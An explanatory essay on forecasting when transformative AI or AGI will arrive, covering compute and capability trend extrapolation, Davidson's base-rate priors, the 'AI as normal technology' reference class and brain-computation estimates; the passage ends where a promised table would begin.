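# Indicators and reference classes for forecasting transformative AI

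## What is forecast, and what an anchor is

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This has not happened yet, so forecasters start from an anchor, which is something they can observe, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, the systems' test scores, the revenue of AI companies, or the time that earlier technologies took to arrive. Two people can use the same anchor and still reach dates decades apart, sometimes only because they are forecasting different events.

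### The events that forecasters date

The term "transformative AI" comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it there as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

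- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
- It could itself be the driving technology, for instance in surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The term "transformative AI" refers to a larger change than many readers assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a far smaller change.

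Such a definition would not settle a bet, so the research group Epoch AI used figures. Its May 2023 paper, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, dates the arrival of transformative AI to the first year after 2022 in which gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak, or fewer than one billion humans remain alive. This defines transformative AI by its effect, but AI may be capable of that effect years before it happens. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. Suppose the AI of 2025 would need ten years to transform the economy, and the AI of 2026 only one. The 2026 system sets off the transition, but the 2025 system could have done so too, and it is unclear which one the forecaster should date.

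Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people. The definition concerns ability, not consequences. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the less demanding term, since a system that was superb at science but poor at much else might transform the world without being general. AGI is also vague, because "as well as people" could mean as well as the median person, the top tenth or everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, instead defines the term by reference to most economically valuable work.

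Many forecasters prefer narrower milestones. The public forecasting site Metaculus has a question about a "general AI system" that must, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test in which human judges try to tell it from a person. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses two milestones inside AI companies, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the Automated Coder as AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

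Forecast dates should be compared only when they refer to the same milestone. Sarma and colleagues report a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap reflects the difference between the questions, not a disagreement about the speed of AI. A forecaster who expects full automation in 2060 is far more bullish than the survey, even though 2060 is later than 2047, because the survey's median for full automation is 2116.

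### From a measurement to a date

An indicator is an observable quantity that a forecaster takes as evidence of how near transformative AI is. To get a date out of it, the forecaster needs its measured value, a rule for extending it into the future, and a threshold, meaning the value at which the forecaster assumes the milestone arrives. The commonest rule is steady doubling:

time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

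The logarithm is the number of doublings left to reach the threshold. Suppose an indicator is at 10 today, doubles every six months, and has a threshold of 640. The threshold is 64 times the present value, so reaching it takes six doublings, or three years. The other rows below change one number at a time.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 6 | 6 months | 3 years |
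| 640 | 6 | 12 months | 6 years |
| 1,280 | 7 | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 6,400 | 9.3 | 6 months | 4.7 years |

If the doubling time is twice as long, the whole wait doubles, but a threshold twice as high adds only one doubling time to it. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about the threshold by a factor of two or ten, though not a million, and still get close to the right year.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a real forecast of this form. Its indicator is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so the quantity that doubles is uplift minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the threshold is instead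 32x, as the group's fuller model implies, the wait is 25 months. The update also derives a doubling time of about three and a half months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which gives a wait of 15 months with the 20x threshold.

Growth need not be steady, and the assumed growth rule can affect a forecast more than any other choice. If each doubling of the invented indicator took a tenth less time than the one before, the six doublings would take 28 months instead of 36, and the indicator would pass every finite threshold within 60 months. Disagreement about the growth rule was one reason the AI Futures Project looked for alternatives to METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The other reason was that its forecasters could not say which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. More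 data on the indicator can correct an estimated doubling time within a year or two, but the choice of threshold rests on judgement until the milestone arrives.

### Starting from past cases

Other forecasters begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that they treat as similar to the present one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. Suppose thirty earlier teams set out to design a school curriculum and six finished within two years. The base rate is 20%, and a forecaster could give the thirty-first team a 20% chance of doing the same without knowing anything about its members. Forecasters call this the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the present case, here the team's plan, skills and progress so far. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the curriculum example to a 1993 paper by Daniel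 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo.

The first difficulty is choosing the class, because a narrower class resembles the case more closely but has fewer members. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Reference class forecasting*, someone estimating how long a psychology textbook will take to write could average over all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. For transformative AI, the closest class has only two members, since Karnofsky's definition names just two earlier transitions in some 10,000 years. A forecaster can widen the class to all major inventions, but would then be comparing AI with things that are not much like it.

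Kokotajlo argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that much of what people call the outside view is intuition or analogy based on a few loosely similar cases. Reference classes earned their reputation where samples were large and the cases closely similar, and he thinks people use that reputation to support weaker reasoning. He would drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and have forecasters say which method they used. Some readers disagreed, and one defended the distinction as a useful one between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. But trend extrapolation can involve both. Extending a curve relies on a pattern, while arguing that this curve, rather than another, drives AI progress is a claim about mechanism.

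The choice of anchor has a large effect on the forecast date. When Epoch AI compared published models, one based on the computation that produced intelligence in nature had a median of 2052, while one based on how long AI research has gone without success had a median after 2100. Epoch AI warned that the models define the milestone somewhat differently, so not all of the gap comes from the choice of anchor.

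### Computation as an indicator

Several well-known forecasts use the amount of computation that goes into training an AI system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

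Counting FLOP misses part of the progress, because researchers also find ways to get the same result with less computation. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the computation needed for a given result. Ho and colleagues estimate that this requirement halves roughly every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. At that rate, methods improve eightfold in two years, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP using methods two years newer than the base year counts as 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

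*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training computation of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives growth in effective compute of between eleven and twelve times a year. Epoch AI's 2023 framework closely fits the scheme of measurement, rule and threshold. The threshold is the training computation that transformative AI requires, and the rule combines growth in spending, cheaper hardware and algorithmic progress. The framework centres the threshold around 10³² FLOP, assuming 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of about three powers of ten. At the growth rate above, a thousandfold error in the threshold shifts the date by a little under three years. If growth slows, as it must once spending reaches some limit, the same error shifts the date by much more.

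Effective compute is less well defined than the FLOP count, however. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that calculating it requires choosing a measure of performance, and a method that saves a lot of compute on one measure may save little on another. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, notes that an innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and ten for a very large one. A single figure for effective compute also doesn't distinguish between achieving existing abilities with less compute and reaching new ones.

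*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates by extrapolation that two innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale. If that is right, slower growth in computation would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who multiplies the two factors as though they were independent will be too optimistic about progress after a slowdown.

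### Grading an anchor before the event

Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, but an anchor leaves a record that people can check before the final date is known.

The most direct way to check an indicator is to compare it with its predicted path. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) does this for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with many dated figures that the same group published in 2025. It reports that progress overall ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but results varied widely between indicators. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, had risen only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. The overall grade therefore depends on how the predictions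 are weighted, and a simple average over individual predictions gave 75%. A good grade supports the measurement and the rule for extending it, but it doesn't test the threshold, because an indicator could keep to its path for years and reach the threshold when the milestone is still far off.

Intermediate milestones test more of the forecast. An anchor that implies a date for transformative AI also implies dates for earlier developments, which may arrive sooner or later than implied. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such milestones, either of which would count against long timelines: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The AI Futures Project's own model failed a test of this sort in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues used an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to calculate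 that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speedup by November at under 4%. METR's estimate is rough, but the miss led Lifland and colleagues to search their model for errors and bring their dates forward.

The last check is how far the forecast date has moved. In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in June 2033. By late 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, more than three years earlier. Forecasts should move when news arrives, but a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should go sometimes earlier and sometimes later. A long run in one direction suggests that the original anchor was off.

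When a forecast changes, readers also need to know which part of it moved. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. It moved partly because new data pointed to a faster doubling time, and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, had cut the threshold from a time horizon of three years to one year, at an 80% success rate. Later measurements can confirm or refute the faster doubling time, but nobody can check his revised judgment about the threshold until an Automated Coder exists.

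## Base rates from earlier technologies

Nobody has built AGI, so forecasters can't calculate a base rate from past successes at building it. They can still count the years of failure and borrow a rate of success from other technologies. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did both for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that most histories treat as the start of AI research. Once a year, this person learns only how much effort is going into AI and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what probability they should assign to AGI arriving by a given later date.

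He counted AI as AGI only if it also cost no more than a human doing the same work. He gave most of his results as the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, which made them easy to compare with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

### Laplace's rule and the years since 1956

The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of N days. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of success (a sunrise) and that, before any observation, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure before the first day. Using the share of past days with a sunrise would instead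 give 100%, which is far too confident after three days.

Every attempt to build AGI so far has failed. If each year up to the end of 2020 counts as one attempt, there have been 64 failures, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/66. Each further failure lowers that chance slightly, to 1/67, 1/68 and so on. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves a chance of about 20% for AGI by 2036.

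Laplace's rule works badly at the start of the record because it gives a 50% chance of success before the first attempt. A forecaster using it in 1956 would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and starting with such a high probability still makes the forecast too high after 64 failures. The early figures also depend on how much time the forecaster counts as one attempt. If an attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI within the first ten years falls from 91% to 83%. If it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

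### A rule with four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's scheme of repeated attempts but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves arbitrary:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first attempt succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried to build it. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance. Laplace's value is 1, and a smaller number means a faster fall.
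- The start date is the point from which failures count as evidence.
- The definition of a trial says what one attempt is, for instance a calendar year or a given increase in research effort.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(N + n/v). With one virtual success, the cancelling shown above works for any N, and the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

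m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule has N = 2, a first-trial probability of 1/2, so 64 years of failure and 16 years to come give a probability of 16/81, the same 20% as before. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the result is 16/379, or about 4%. Since the years of failure are the same, the difference comes entirely from what the forecaster believed in 1956 about the chances of AGI. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of AGI within the first 299 years of trying.

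A low first-trial probability also makes failure less informative. Sixty-four failures reduce Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but they reduce a starting chance of 1/300 only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that the long wait for AGI is weak evidence that it won't arrive soon. Within his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have thought from the outset that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

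Two of the other inputs matter much less. One is the number of virtual successes, which he chose by asking how much a run of failures should change someone's mind. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, fifty failures cut it to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, which seemed to him too large a change, and to 1/105 with ten, which seemed too small. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 2036 figure stays between 3.6% and 4.2% across that range.

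Starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the figure from 4.2% to 4.8%. The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting every year since then equally would cut the figure to 0.2%, but technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world, so he weighted each year by its technological progress. The whole period before 1956 then counted as only 139 modern years, and the figure came out at 3.1%.

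### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the remaining number. The last column below applies the formula above to each class, with 64 failures and one virtual success.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
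| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or on stricter assumptions below 1/300 | Below 9%, or below 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors treats ambitious technologies as the most relevant reference class, because AI researchers are openly trying to build AGI. He lists 11 such technologies, which took a median of 75 years to develop. The list leaves out projects that never succeeded, so his cautious estimate assumes a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort.

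The class of technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method. If the same reasoning, applied to every grand project under way, implied that several would transform the world within ten years, something would be wrong with the reasoning. He guessed that there were ten such projects and that an average of fewer than 0.5 would succeed in a decade. He counted only two past technologies that transformed work and society. AGI is less likely to arrive in any given year than some transformative technology of any kind, so the rate for transformative technologies is an upper limit on the annual probability of AGI.

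For mathematics, the research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. This figure rests on the best data of the four, but he considered it the least informative, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak. His preferred range was 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and he thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

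### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people and computers than a year in 1960, so Davidson also tried defining trials by research effort. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. He set the first-trial probability so that this version would give the same forecast as counting years if AI research grew by 4.3% a year, the average for research in the United States between 1930 and 2014. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year.

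At that rate, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field, so the 64 past years count as about 159 typical years and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. Faster growth therefore adds both past failures and future chances. With N = 300, the added chances matter more, and the result rises from 4% to 8%.

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. To relate computation to research, he used OpenAI's finding that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half doublings of efficiency. Total researcher-years would have doubled about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He assumed that computing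 would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest training run would then cost somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. The result was about 10%. Including estimates based on the computation done by brains and by evolution, some of which imply a much later start date, raised it to 15%.

His final estimate mixes these versions. He began with a 30% weight on each of the three definitions of a trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then updated the weights by how probable each had made the absence of AGI by 2020. The mixture gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimate of 1% by 2036 uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and puts no weight on the definition based on computation. His high estimate of 18% uses 1/100 and mostly starts counting trials in 2000. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) reports that the central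 distribution gives a 10% chance by about 2044 and a median after 2100.

### AI in the same class as electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor chose a different reference class, general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computers and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as those technologies did, over decades. The term doesn't imply minor effects, since electricity changed nearly everything.

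Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners who replaced steam with electric power but left the rest of the factory unchanged gained little. The gains came after they reorganised whole factories around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go through similar stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Better models directly speed up only the first stage.

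They offered some evidence that AI was already following this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attached no probabilities to their forecast and described it as the median outcome.

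This forecast is about when AI will have its effects, whereas Davidson's is about when the ability will exist. Both could be right. If AGI arrived in 2036 and then took as long to transform the economy as electricity did, the transformation would come in the 2070s.

Several critics accepted the forecast of gradual change but rejected the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI continuous with past technologies. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan described chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. A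 system that could do this would need something close to human generality, which electricity does not have.

The journalist Derek Thompson raised the same question about AI's reference class in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He thought the data on jobs so far fitted a normal technology but that the risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, did not. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow diffusion. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt, so the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. The comparison with electricity can therefore support a forecast about employment but not one about how soon AI becomes dangerous.

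Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, emphasized recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. If AI research speeds itself up, the history of slower technologies may be a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so a better technical design cannot remove them. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement succeeded.

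By July 2026 the qualification was part of the main claim. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity makes the future unlike the past. He said the last stage, in which organisations reshape themselves, takes decades and had not really begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. He also accepted one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He thought the models of 2026 could transform the economy without further improvement, given a couple of decades for everything else to catch up.

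### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and statistics alone cannot determine which class to use. This reference class problem is acute for AGI, which is both a goal that a scientific field has set itself and a general-purpose technology. AGI might also change the rate of economic growth, which would place it in a third class, with past changes of that kind. Even within a single class, ambitious technologies, Davidson's figures for the chance of AGI by 2036 range from 0.5% to 12%.

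His own solution was to use several classes, weight each by its relevance, and hope that many weak arguments would together narrow the range. This at least stops a forecaster from picking only the class that gives the answer they want. But he set the weights by intuition, so someone with different intuitions could get a different forecast from the same four classes.

The record of failure can rule out the extreme candidates, but it helps much less in choosing among the values that people actually argue over. Laplace's rule gave a chance of only 1.5% that 64 attempts would all fail, while a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave 82%, which counts heavily against Laplace. The chance of 64 failures is 43% at a first-trial probability of 1/50 and 94% at 1/1000, and a forecaster's initial preference easily outweighs that factor of about two.

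Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* quotes Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, as saying that people around him have been putting AGI two years away ever since 2017. Ding takes this as a reason to lean towards the diffusion view. The failed forecasts count against the people who made them, but they are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since a run of premature predictions would also precede an AGI that arrived in 2030.

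The Knight First Amendment Institute essay chooses its reference class by mechanism. It compares AI with electricity because both have to pass through products, habits and institutions, and it gives evidence that these are slowing AI down. This is a better reason than resemblance alone, and critics can test each part of it. It also means the comparison applies only to questions that the mechanism governs. Slow institutions are a good reason to expect hospitals to change slowly, but a poor reason to expect AI companies to be slow in automating their own research, because there the developer and the user are the same organisation.

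The most defensible approach is to use one reference class for when the ability arrives and another for how long its effects take to spread, then revise both estimates with direct evidence. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for this kind of revision, and in 2023 he built a model based on computation. His 2021 framework leaves out how capable AI systems already are and how fast they are improving, which he acknowledged some people regard as the most important evidence.

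### What can be graded by late 2026

An 8% chance of AGI by 2036 is hard to grade even in 2036, because an unlikely event can still happen. The six years since the forecast are also a weak test, because the chance of no AGI from 2021 to 2026 was 98% with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 92% even under Laplace's rule.

However, those years exposed a weakness in treating each calendar year as a trial, because no improvement in AI short of AGI itself can then raise the estimate. Six more years without AGI cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 16/379 (4.2%) to 10/379 (2.6%), while Metaculus forecasters, who could take AI's progress into account, moved their date earlier. Davidson warned in 2021 that his near-term figures were too high because the systems of the time were so far from AGI, but by 2026 leaving out the state of the technology was more likely to make them too low.

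His assumptions about computation are easier to check. He assumed that the largest training run of 2020, for the language model GPT-3, used 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost $4.6 million. In his cautious case, spending reaches $100 million and computing becomes 100 times cheaper by 2036, which allows a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs grew 4.1-fold a year, the estimated rate for notable models, they would have reached that level in early 2026, ten years earlier.

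Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that can be tested without waiting decades. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Contests that give AI systems and expert teams the same questions can test the forecasting prediction. A tie would be consistent with it, while a clear and lasting lead for AI would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some vagueness in the original essay about how much to allow for ordinary human failings such as poor calibration.

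Narayanan and Kapoor have also applied their central claim about diffusion to the short term. When asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". This can soon be checked, although many people who expect AGI in the 2030s also expect a quiet 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that a breakthrough in capabilities should not cast doubt on their view, so new models and benchmark records cannot settle whether they are right. The relevant measurements are how many hours people spend using AI, what they use it for, and whether organisations are changing to make use of it.

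Recursive self-improvement at an AI company would be a sharper test of the comparison with electricity. Narayanan holds that this could happen in a laboratory without suddenly putting people out of work. If the economy still took decades to change, the comparison would hold even in the case its critics consider most damaging. A transformation within a few years would refute it.

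## Early forecasts from computer power

An older group of forecasts relied almost entirely on how capable the machines are, which Davidson's base rates leave out. The forecasters estimated how many operations per second would match the human brain, then extrapolated the fall in computing prices to find the year when an affordable machine would reach that speed. They expected human-level AI some time after that year, but disagreed about how long after.

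### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot-vision programs already did a similar job, so he could use them to convert nerve tissue into computation. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

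Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is loose because he offered no separate evidence for that fraction.

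The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the threshold of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, but Moravec expected their owners to keep them for scientific work. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say $1,000 for the "brain". A new laptop he mentioned in *Rise of the Robots* cost $1,600 in 1999 and ran at just over 500 million instructions per second, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10⁸. Reaching 10¹⁴ for the same price would take about 18 doublings. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, the $1,000 "brain" would arrive in 2035, 2026 and 2017 respectively, and Moravec's own estimate was the 2020s.

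He expected machine minds to arrive later than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robots with this much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He based his view that software would follow hardware on the history of AI. From 1960 to 1990 AI researchers worked on machines that ran at about a million instructions per second, because their budgets per project shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. Progress picked up when faster machines arrived. For example, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at ten million instructions per second, and began learning unusual typefaces from examples at a hundred million.

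### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil set a higher threshold but assumed faster growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that reproducing the function of every brain region would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He estimated that simulating each connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹, multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second and 10³ calculations per signal.

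Kurzweil wrote in Scientific American that computer speed per unit cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years, and was by then doubling every year. He therefore fitted a curve on which the growth rate itself grows:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

The curve reaches 10¹⁶ around 2023. By about 2037 it is 100,000 times higher, so one cent buys as much computer power as $1,000 did in 2023.

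Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045 for the "Singularity", uses a different threshold, the combined capacity of all human brains, which he put at 10²⁶ calculations per second. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines would add roughly 10²⁶ calculations per second. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the same annual budget would buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

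Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, which he first gave in 1999, according to Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. That allows about six years for software to catch up after the hardware date on his 2005 curve. In Edge's interview *The Singularity*, he said many observers accepted that the hardware would arrive within about twenty years, but that the software was more controversial.

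### Carlsmith's review of the brain

By 2020, neuroscience offered better evidence than a single comparison with the retina. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do. The minimum could be lower, since the brain may not be the most efficient design.

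Carlsmith gave most weight to counting the signals between neurons. A shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the arithmetic. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought this would probably also cover learning and the processes that determine whether a neuron fires, though he was less sure about learning. Kurzweil's detailed figure is much higher mainly because he assumed 100 signals a second at each connection and 1,000 calculations for each signal.

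The other three methods served mostly as checks:

- The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, for instance, and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times his figure, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence that his main range was too low, since the networks may use far more computation than the job requires.
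- The brain runs on about 20 watts. An idealised computer with that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard FLOP per second. The brain might work in a way that escapes this limit, but Carlsmith thought it unlikely that matching it would take more.
- The brain's internal communication, compared with that of supercomputers, suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He had not vetted this estimate.

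Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's capabilities, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He did not use these figures to forecast a date, and warned that even if they were right, AI as capable as the brain might not come soon.

### What a factor of 1,000 does to the date

The estimates differ far more than the dates do. At a symposium in 2000, the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied, in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), that an error of a factor of 1,000 would delay his forecast by 9 years, a factor of a million by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by 26 years.

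A 1,000-fold increase in computing power per dollar is about ten doublings, so it takes about ten years if each doubling takes one year, and twenty if each takes two. Kurzweil got nine years because the doubling time keeps shrinking in his projection. The table below starts from prices that Carlsmith gives for 2020, when a V100, a processor widely used for AI, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that price, $1,000 bought up to 10¹³ FLOP per second. The last two columns show when $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match each estimate for the brain.

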